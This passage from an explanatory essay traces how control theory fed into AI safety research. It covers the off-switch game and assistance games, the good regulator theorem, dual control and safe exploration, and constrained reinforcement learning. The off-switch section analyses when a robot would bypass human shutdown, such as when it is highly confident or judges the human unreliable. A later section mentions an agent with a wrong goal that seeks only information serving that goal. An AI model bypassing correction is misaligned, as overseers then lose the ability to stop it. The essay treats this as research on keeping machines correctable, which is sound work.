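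The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$, which may be positive or negative. The robot wants to maximise value for the human but does not know $U$. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

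$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth $+10$ and a 40% chance that it is worth $-10$. Acting at once is worth 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the bad case, so $\Delta$ is 4. An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can ignore uncertainty about its reward and use the average, but the robot cannot do so here because it can learn about what the human wants from the human's decision, without any penalty for waiting.

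The result depends on the human's judgement. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the stakes. With the numbers above, waiting is worth $6 - 10\varepsilon$, so the robot still prefers to wait if the human errs less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is worth $9.9 - 10\varepsilon$ and acting at once is worth 9.8, so the robot prefers to act if the human errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A robot that is certain of $U$ defers only to a perfectly rational human. They do not think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which treats $U$ as a random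 choice by nature before play begins, also warns that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational.

Wiener thought that intelligence and subservience conflict, as they did in the clever Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman master. "The Off-Switch Game" shows that a robot can have its own reason to accept correction if it is unsure what the human wants and thinks the human is a good judge. But in the model, the robot announces its plan and waits, and the human has unlimited time to respond. The model therefore doesn't address Wiener's problem of a machine that finishes before anyone can react. It also omits uncertainty about what the robot is planning, which the paper leaves for future work.

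### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a more general model that researchers now often call an *assistance game*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a human act and infers which reward function the human is maximising. In an assistance game, the human and the robot act together, and both receive the same reward $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ is the human's action, $a^R$ is the robot's, and $\theta$ is a parameter, known only to the human, that describes what the human wants.

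Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best strategy for the pair depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$. The pair's problem reduces to that of a single decision maker who cannot see part of the state, and the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. Such problems are still hard, but problems with two decision makers who know different things are, in general, exponentially harder. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made computing the exact solution several orders of magnitude faster and dropped the assumption that the human is rational.

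A person who focuses only on doing a task well may be a bad teacher. Suppose a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.52$ slightly prefers paperclips, and working alone she would make two of them. But the robot would then probably infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 in value on her own items. If the robot infers from this that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51.

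In 1960, Wiener told people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. An assistance game removes the need to be sure, because the robot treats the purpose as unknown and keeps learning about it. *God and Golem, Inc.* comes closer to this idea. Wiener discussed tasks such as translation, where nobody can reduce good work to formal rules, and proposed that an expert translator should act as critic and teach the machine "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils". The machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course. This is an early version of the idea of training language models on human ratings, though Wiener had no theorem about how the critic should behave. Assistance games also simplify the problem by assuming that the human knows the parameter $\theta$ from the start and that $\theta$ never changes during the game, whereas Wiener thought that a society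 has to reconsider what it is optimising every generation or so.

Researchers in this line of work fully credit Wiener for the warning, to which they added their own theorems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call his article "one of the earliest explanations" of what goes wrong when a powerful machine has an incorrect objective. Russell later used Wiener's phrase "The Purpose Put into the Machine" as the title of an essay.

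Other parts of the alignment community paid less attention to Wiener. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), posted on LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser, gives a timeline of early arguments about AI risk from Samuel Butler in 1863 to 1993. It has no entry for Wiener, whose name appears only in a comment that quotes a 1974 paper. When a reader asked whether such history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that he had hoped to find a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but had not found one. His experience suggests that people still knew the arguments but not where they came from. However, he was looking for ideas about superintelligence, so he could easily have overlooked a remark about drivers' reaction times.

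### What Conant and Ashby proved

Alignment researchers also inherited the good regulator theorem from cybernetics. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist known for the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can achieve. In 1970 he and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is right, any AI system that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them, which researchers could hope to find and inspect.

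The proof is short. A system is in some state $s$, which varies at random. The regulator sees $s$ and chooses a response $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B, and that A is more common overall. The regulator could then lower the entropy by always producing A in that state. If this moved the overall split from 60–40 to 70–30, for example, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never mixes outcomes within one state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest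 such regulator uses only one response in each state, so its response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$.

In the good regulator theorem, a "model" is only a function from the system's states to the regulator's responses. The regulator need not predict or store anything, since it receives the whole state before it responds. The function may even be constant. A roof keeps the floor dry in all weather, so it counts as a good regulator and, by this definition, as a model of the weather. The theorem also measures success by the entropy of outcomes, regardless of whether they are desirable, so a driver who crashes every time is a perfect regulator. The mathematics is correct, but it does not support the paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", in any ordinary sense of "model".

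In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stronger result, the *internal model principle* for linear plants. A controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance, and keeps doing so when the plant's parameters shift slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, when a car climbs a long, steady slope, a cruise controller that responds only to the present error will settle slightly below the set speed, because it needs some error to hold the throttle open. If it also responds to the running total of past errors, the error disappears. The total can hold a constant value when the error is zero, which makes it a model of a constant slope. The "model" here is an identifiable part of the controller.

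### Two repairs

The alignment researcher John Wentworth repaired the theorem in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. In his version, the regulator no longer sees the state $s$ perfectly. It receives an observation $x$ that may contain little information about the state, and its best response depends on $x$ only through $p(s \mid x)$, the probability of each state given $x$. The regulator must also store a summary of $x$ before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary has to preserve all of those probabilities.

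To see why, suppose one observation means an 80% chance of a hill ahead and another means a 40% chance. One possible task is to accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 if there is a hill and loses 1 if there is not. The bet is worth $+0.6$ on average after the first observation and $-0.2$ after the second, so a regulator that stored the same summary for both would choose wrongly in one case. Whenever two observations imply different probabilities, some bet of this kind separates them. A summary that works for every such task is a model in the usual sense, because it records how likely each state of the world is.

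Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, including ones that take long sequences of steps, in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on all these goals, its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$.

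The proof is a procedure for extracting these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. The agent can choose as its goal either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A capable agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. It prefers "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 7$, so the switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 70%. Longer sequences give finer estimates, and the bound on the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of trials. Richens and colleagues show that no such extraction is possible for agents that care only about the next step.

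Even this theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information for an outsider to reconstruct a model. It does not locate one inside a neural network. The result is weaker than the internal model principle, but it holds for agents whose design nobody understands. Both repairs also needed conditions that the 1970 theorem lacks, above all a wide range of tasks. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates what they proved, so alignment researchers lost little by coming to it late and would have learned more from Francis and Wonham.

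## Safe exploration and dual control

A controller that needs a model of its plant but lacks one must learn it by acting, and some of those actions may do damage. Amodei and colleagues added this problem, called safe exploration, to the AI safety agenda in 2016. Control engineers had been working on a closely related problem since Feldbaum introduced *dual control* in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), published in a Soviet automation journal.

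A dual controller's actions both steer the plant and yield information about it. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described a mixture of trial actions, which the controller takes to learn, and directive actions, which bring the plant to the required state. The two can conflict. For example, if a cruise control computer in an unfamiliar car opens the throttle sharply, it learns how strongly the engine responds, but the car leaves its set speed.

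### Beliefs as part of the state

Feldbaum's solution was to enlarge the state. If the plant has an unknown parameter, what the controller knows about that parameter affects what it will do later, so this knowledge belongs in the state too. In the simplest case, two numbers sum it up: a best estimate $m$ and a variance $P$, which measures the uncertainty around the estimate. Each new measurement changes both. Bellman's recursion then applies to the physical state $x$, the estimate and the variance together:

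$$V_t(x,m,P) = \min_u \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,u) + V_{t+1}(x',m',P')\right].$$

Here $u$ is the input, or action, $c$ is the cost, and primes mark values after the next measurement. Because $m'$ and $P'$ depend on $u$, the recursion accounts for how useful information from an action lowers later costs, so the designer does not need to add a separate reward for curiosity. Feldbaum derived the optimal algorithm in general form in *Dual control theory. II* (1960).

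The optimal dual controller is hard to compute. With ten unknown parameters, the controller has to track ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances, and the recursion has to compute a value for every combination of these 65 numbers. The enlarged problem is also nonlinear, even when the plant is linear. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show that the expected cost has no closed form even for a plant with one state variable, one unknown parameter and two steps to go. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, summed up 35 years of work by saying that the optimum is easy to characterise but numerically demanding. Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, still describe exact dual control as tractable only for relatively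 small problems.

### Certainty equivalence, caution and probing

A small example shows what the optimum has to balance. Suppose the plant's output is

$$y = bu + e,$$

where $e$ is noise with variance 1, and the controller wants $y$ to equal a target $r$. It does not know $b$, which has mean $m$ and variance $P$. Leaving the noise aside, the expected squared error is

$$(r - mu)^2 + Pu^2.$$

The term $(r-mu)^2$ is the squared error the controller would make if its estimate were right. The term $Pu^2$ is the additional expected squared error from uncertainty about $b$, and it grows with the size of the input.

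*Certainty equivalence* means treating the estimate as the truth. The controller ignores $Pu^2$ and applies $u = r/m$. *Caution* means minimising the whole expression, which gives

$$u = \frac{mr}{m^2 + P}.$$

*Probing* means choosing an input partly for what it will teach. After one measurement the variance of $b$ falls to

$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2},$$

so larger inputs teach more. With $r = 1$, $m = 0.2$ and $P = 1$, the choices compare as follows. The probe of 2 is an arbitrary example.

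| Choice | Input $u$ | Expected squared error now | Variance of $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Caution | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A probe | 2 | 4.36 | 0.20 |
| Certainty equivalence | 5 | 25 | 0.04 |

Certainty equivalence performs terribly here, although it learns a lot by accident because a small estimate of $b$ leads to a large input. Had the estimate been 10, the input would have been 0.1 and the controller would have learned almost nothing. Compared with caution, the probe adds 3.4 to the cost and removes four fifths of the variance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain to use the information. None remain after the last step, so the optimal controller always ends with caution.

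Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solved a similar problem exactly for two steps. The best input is $-\theta$ for an unknown $\theta$ with estimate $\hat\theta$ and variance $P$. Apart from a constant, the first input should minimise

$$u^2 + 2\hat\theta u + \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2}.$$

The fraction is the uncertainty left for the second step, and the other terms are the cost of acting now. When $\hat\theta = 0$, a certainty-equivalent controller does nothing. The optimal controller also does nothing when $P \le 1$, but when $P = 2$ it applies an input of about 0.71 in either direction, purely to learn. Even in this tiny problem, Wang and colleagues had to approximate the solution for more than two steps.

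### How caution switches itself off

In the cautious row of the table, the controller applies a small input because its estimate of $b$ is uncertain. The small input yields almost no information about $b$, so the estimate stays uncertain and the controller keeps applying small inputs.

The problem gets worse if $b$ also drifts over time. Suppose the drift adds 0.05 to the variance between steps. The cautious input removes only about 0.036, so the controller is less certain after the step than before it, and its next input is smaller. As long as its estimate stays at 0.2, a cautious input can never remove more than $m^2 = 0.04$ of variance in one step, however large the variance has become, so the variance keeps growing. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. The name dates back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), and Klenske and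 Hennig trace the finding to a 1967 book by Masanao Aoki. In the lecture notes *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), Ritschel concludes that cautious controllers suit plants whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not time-varying plants in general.

Caution alone can keep an agent from ever learning how its actions affect the system it controls. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stand still, but it is dangerous in a system that becomes unsafe without intervention. When a car is drifting out of its lane, for example, a cautious controller holds back when it needs to steer.

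Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much turn-off can raise a controller's cost. In one of their seven simulated cases, a constant push drove the plant away from its target, and the controller had two moves and an initial estimate of zero for $b$. Certainty equivalence, caution and two more elaborate methods all began by applying no input, and their cost averaged 24.10 over 10,000 runs. A method that accounted for the value of probing applied an input of 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. The best possible first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

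In the other six cases, plain caution had a lower average cost than probing, sometimes by very little. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since any nonzero input revealed something about $b$. Probing was therefore essential in one situation and slightly harmful in the rest, so these results support it less strongly than the theory might suggest.

Practical dual controllers start from caution and repair it. Ritschel lists several ways to do so: set a minimum size for the input, put a limit on the uncertainty, add a probing signal, or change the cost so that it rewards information. In the example above, one version of the last repair gives

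$$u = \frac{mr}{m^2 - \rho P},$$

where the designer chooses $\rho$. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives caution and $\rho = 0$ gives certainty equivalence, while a positive $\rho$ makes the controller experiment. With the numbers in the table, $\rho = 0.02$ doubles the certainty-equivalent input to 10. As $\rho$ approaches 0.04 the input grows without limit, because the reward for information then cancels the penalty for missing the target. A reward for learning needs a separate limit on harm.

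### From dual control to exploration bonuses

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a reward an *exploration bonus*. The learner receives extra reward for trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. Richard Sutton used bonuses in 1990. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) drew on control theory to give them a systematic basis, as the title acknowledges. They combined a statistical model of the learner's uncertainty with a 1965 certainty-equivalence approximation from a form of dual control. They tested the method on mazes with movable barriers, where a learner that stops exploring can miss a path that has opened since its last visit.

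Klenske and Hennig equated dual control with *Bayesian reinforcement learning*, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and plans for how its own actions will change that distribution. Because the two are the same problem, results about one apply to the other. According to their paper, specialists in Bayesian reinforcement learning knew the control papers, but the work was not widely known. Klenske and Hennig rewrote a 1973 dual control algorithm in the language of machine learning and extended it to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and to small neural networks.

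An exploration bonus measures how uncertain the learner is about an action now, but not how useful what it learns could be later. That works reasonably well when training consists of *episodes*, separate runs that each start from a reset. In a single continuing run, nobody will return the plant to a familiar state after a bad experiment, so the controller has to choose its experiments much more carefully.

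Simple methods have nevertheless done well on linear plants. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), which cites Feldbaum, studies the linear quadratic regulator with a "dual exploration bonus". It notes that certainty equivalence with well-timed probing noise achieves sublinear regret, meaning that the average extra loss per step, compared with the best controller, shrinks towards zero.

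In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) exactly solves another case, in which an adversary picks both the disturbances and the unknown parameters of a linear plant with one input. The resulting controller adds a random term to the plant's input while it has little data and becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalence controller once it has enough. To get an explicit formula, Rantzer assumes that the designer knows how the plant behaves without input and is uncertain only about the input's effect.

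### Harm that cannot be undone

All of these controllers can recover from a bad experiment. If the output misses its target by 5 today, the error adds to the controller's total loss, but the controller can try again tomorrow. Recovery isn't possible when an experiment destroys the system, as when a helicopter crashes.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, built their definition of safety around this difference. Most guarantees for exploration in reinforcement learning assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the learner can eventually recover from every mistake. Physical systems rarely satisfy this. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the learner to keep a way home. Suppose someone recalls the learner at a random time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. Its exploration policy is safe at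 level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\left(\text{return from } s_T \text{ to the starting state under } \pi_r\right) \geq \delta.$$

The probability covers both the randomness of the environment and the learner's uncertainty about it. A single return policy must work in all the environments the learner considers possible, because the learner cannot take a route back without knowing which route it is.

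Planning with the average model is not enough either. Suppose a rover assigns a 50% probability to being able to climb a certain slope. The average model treats every attempt as an independent coin toss, so it predicts that a rover that keeps trying will eventually succeed. In reality the slope is either climbable or not, so there is a 50% chance that the rover will be stuck forever. This is the mistake of certainty equivalence, and here it can end the mission.

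Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Moldovan and Abbeel instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their program plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which acts as caution, and adds a bonus for seeing new terrain, which encourages probing. For the rover, the penalty is twice the variance of whether a move succeeds.

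They tested this on a simulated rover in a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter and hard to leave. An explorer without safety constraints soon got stuck in one, and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 when the required probability of being able to return was 0.98, and 35,975 when it was 0.70. Some safety made exploration more productive because it kept the rover moving, but further increases in safety made the map less complete.

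The paper cites control research on reachability and learning-based control, but nothing on dual control. The penalty and the bonus are a partial rediscovery of it. The return condition is new relative to the dual control work above, which measures harm only by squared error. A designer could add a crash to Feldbaum's recursion as a state with a very large loss that the plant never leaves. The optimal controller would then weigh the risk of a crash against the value of the experiment, but nobody can compute that controller for a realistic plant, and approximating it gives no guarantee about crashes. Moldovan and Abbeel instead fix the acceptable risk in advance and use a conservative approximation.

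### A forum dispute over what safe exploration means

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether safe exploration is a distinct problem. According to Rohin Shah, the term usually meant in machine learning that an agent makes no accidental mistakes. Evan Hubinger replied in the forum post *Exploring Safe Exploration* that "accidental" has no clear meaning here. Any failure the engineer did not intend could count as an accident, which would cover most of AI safety. If an accident is something the agent did not intend, avoiding accidents just means being competent.

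Hubinger preferred to distinguish exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A learner explores within an episode without encouragement, because what it finds can raise its reward before the episode ends. Knowledge that helps only in later episodes doesn't raise its current reward, so designers have to add an incentive to seek it, and that incentive can conflict with the current task. For example, a car might crash to collect data about crashes. In Hubinger's view, safe exploration research tries to make this artificial exploration across episodes less harmful.

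Shah answered that he had only reported how the field used the term and did not want alignment researchers to give it a competing meaning. He agreed that the definition made little sense for very powerful systems, but he found it usable for current ones, because engineers want to train a self-driving car without a single collision and can use their knowledge to guide the training, for example through human intervention or shields. He then asked for a case that would count as improving exploration across episodes but not as preventing accidents. Hubinger did not give one, saying he doubted that the idea of an accidental mistake was meaningful enough to supply an example. Shah had the stronger argument for the systems of the time, since a new definition changes little if nobody can distinguish it from the old one in practice.

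Dual control explains why Hubinger's distinction exists. A cautious controller that plans one step ahead never probes, because the benefit of probing comes after that step. A learner that plans one episode ahead ignores the next episode for the same reason. Another commenter proposed treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and minimising the total regret, which is close to Feldbaum's solution, though the commenter didn't mention him. If a catastrophe would dominate that total, a good learner has to be careful and still gather information. Aray, a commenter who had worked on OpenAI's test suite Safety Gym, expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, because humans learn without them.

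Hubinger accepted that, but argued that an agent that has learned the wrong goal will look for information that helps it reach that goal, and has no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong. Feldbaum's theory of dual control does not cover this problem, because it assumes that the cost function is known and only the plant is uncertain. Assistance games, in which the robot is unsure what the human wants, give the robot a reason to investigate, but only if its designers have built in the right uncertainty from the start.

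### Two methods from 2026

Recent methods combine caution and probing with an explicit limit on harm. They require every policy the learner tries to be safe, not just the final one (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, 2026).

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slow but safe policy, which may come from a simulator or old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, must keep the expected cost of an episode under a fixed limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the safe policy took over after that action. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4 (invented numbers that ignore discounting). The learner may act if the forecast is 5, but if it is 7, the safe policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

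SOOPER uses its estimate of its own uncertainty, $\sigma$, twice. It adds a multiple of $\sigma$ to the forecast cost, which makes it cautious. When it plans its next policy inside its model, it also adds a multiple of $\sigma$ to the reward, which makes it probe. Wendl and colleagues need the second term because the best policy may at first look unsafe under some model that the data have not yet ruled out. A learner that only avoids doubtful policies never collects the data that would show they are safe. This is another form of the turn-off problem in dual control. Wendl and colleagues call the remedy *expansion* of the safe set and credit earlier reinforcement learning papers for it, but their references include no work on dual control.

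SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, and it matched or beat every other method that stayed within the limits. Wendl and colleagues also ran it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to pass three tyres to reach its goal. Over five repetitions, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the original policy while keeping within the safety limit.

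The accompanying theorem guarantees safety with high probability and sublinear regret. It assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and an initial safe policy. The safety guarantee limits the expected cost, so an individual run may still exceed the limit. The theorem also relies on resets between episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from one continuous run, which is the setting in which Feldbaum posed the dual control problem.

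*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same Zurich university, replaces the bonus with a constraint. The learner pursues reward greedily and explores only when its greedy policy would not bring in enough information. Limits on uncertainty were already among the standard repairs for turn-off that Ritschel lists. For safety, the learner draws several possible models at random and accepts only policies that stay within the safety limit in all of them. If each draw had a hypothetical 1% chance of being close enough to the true model, the learner would need 299 draws to be 95% sure that at least one was. The general theory can require far more, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

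Their review of related work does not mention dual control either, but one co-author, the control researcher Melanie Zeilinger, has published on it. The missing citation is therefore weak evidence of what the team knew, but readers from machine learning will not find the older results by following the references.

Vignola and colleagues also point out that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can be certified safe if the plant might do anything. Dual control also requires prior knowledge, though less visibly, in the probability distribution the controller starts with. If that distribution assigns almost no probability to the real plant, the optimal dual controller will plan its experiments for the wrong plant.

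The safety limit may also be uncertain. SOOPER's theorem assumes the cost function is known, but the version in the experiments learns it from data. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses data to calculate a statistical lower bound on how far a policy is from breaking each constraint, and no update may use more than half of that margin. Under the theorem's assumptions, all exploratory policies across $T$ updates stay within the constraints with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in 100,000, this guarantee is 99% for a thousand updates but only 90% for ten thousand, so a long training run needs a much smaller $\delta$.

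Control researchers have started to borrow from reinforcement learning in return. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) combines Feldbaum's term "dual control" with reinforcement learning's "exploration" in its title, and cites both papers on dual control and work on optimism and pessimism in deep reinforcement learning.

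## Constrained reinforcement learning and the control of penalties

SOOPER keeps the expected cost of an episode under a fixed limit while it learns to earn more reward. Much recent work on safe reinforcement learning frames its problem this way. The formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which engineers applied to communication networks long before anyone applied it to AI safety.

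The model adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process. One or more cost functions $c_i$ assign a cost to each step, just as the reward function assigns a reward, and each cost has a limit $d_i$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of the reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ the same total for cost $i$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

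The designer of a delivery robot does not have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth, only how many collisions are tolerable.

### The linear programme and the biased coin

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For a finite set of states, Altman reduces the problem to a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The unknowns are the *occupation measure* $x(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the plant spends in state $s$ while the controller takes action $a$. With one constraint and a starting distribution $\mu$, the programme is

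$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The last line requires the time spent in each state to match the rate at which the plant enters it. The best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

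An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not. Suppose a radio transmitter earns a reward of 10 per step at full power and 6 at low power, at costs of 4 and 1, and its average cost may not exceed 2. Always using full power breaks the limit, while always using low power earns 6 and leaves part of the budget unused. If the transmitter chooses full power at random with probability one third, its average cost is exactly 2 and its average reward is 7.33.

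Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that if any policy can meet a single constraint, an optimal one either never randomises or tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two policies that never do. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends the result to $K$ constraints and shows that the controller never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. Engineers who deploy a trained policy by always taking its most probable action remove this randomness, which can break the limit. For example, if a transmitter had a limit of 2.8 and its best policy used full power 60% of the time, the version without randomness would always use full power and reach 4, which exceeds the limit.

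### From networks to robots

Beutler and Ross worked in a control engineering programme at the University of Michigan, and their examples were computer and communication systems. One constraint they suggested was an absolute limit on how often a system crashes. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, explains why networks needed several limits at once. In the old telephone network, every call needed the same resources and quality. Later networks carried voice, video and data together, and each type of traffic had its own acceptable delay and rate of loss. Some networks guaranteed these limits by contract for the length of a session. Engineers still use the model for this purpose. *Performing Load Balancing under Constraints* (2025) applies it to choosing which server receives each incoming job.

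A linear programme needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for a walking robot. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, searched among neural network policies instead. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. Each step maximises the estimated gain in reward while keeping the estimated cost within $d$ and the new action probabilities within an average distance $\delta$ of the old ones. The estimates contain errors, so the true cost can still exceed the limit, but by no more than

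$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ (illustrative values), the bound is 140, which is more than five times a limit of 25. The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on its experiments. In one, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, and CPO held their cost close to the limit.

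OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of 18 constrained tasks, which combine three simulated robots, three goals and two levels of danger. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued that a single reward is inadequate because nobody can tell in advance which penalty corresponds to a required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

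The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Averaged over the 18 tasks, CPO exceeded it by 59% as much as a learner with no constraint, while two versions of an older technique, the Lagrangian method, exceeded it by only 2% and 3% as much. Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 result, and they inferred that approximation errors hurt CPO on harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of danger that CPO used in most of the original experiments. The Lagrangian versions were safer but earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward overall, and at most 5% with the four-legged robot.

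Critics of constrained learning objected that somebody still has to write the cost function, so the method only moves the problem of stating what people want. Ray and colleagues replied that a cost function, like a reward, can be learned from human data. They also conjectured that a rule against hitting people would transfer from one job to another more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. That would make the cost function easier to reuse, but it would not ensure that the function correctly states what people want.

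Both papers cite Altman's 1999 book where they define the model, so they borrowed the model rather than rediscovering it. Neither cites Beutler and Ross, but the Lagrangian method is also in Altman's book.

### Why the penalty oscillates

The Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called the *multiplier*, on cost. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right).$$

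For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r - \lambda c$. Beutler and Ross proved that raising $\lambda$ never raises the cost of the best policy, but the cost can fall in a sudden jump. The transmitter scores $10 - 4\lambda$ at full power and $6 - \lambda$ at low power, so the best policy always uses full power when $\lambda$ is below $4/3$ and always uses low power when it is above. No fixed $\lambda$ makes the one-third mixture the only best policy. Achiam and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a four-legged robot, which incurred massive costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

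The usual algorithm therefore adjusts the price during training. After each measurement of the cost, it sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c - d)\right),$$

where $K_I$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls while the cost is below it. Wireless engineers use a close equivalent. *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks with Application to Delay Constrained Wireless* (2009) gives each cost constraint a "virtual queue", an imaginary backlog that grows with overspending and drains with underspending.

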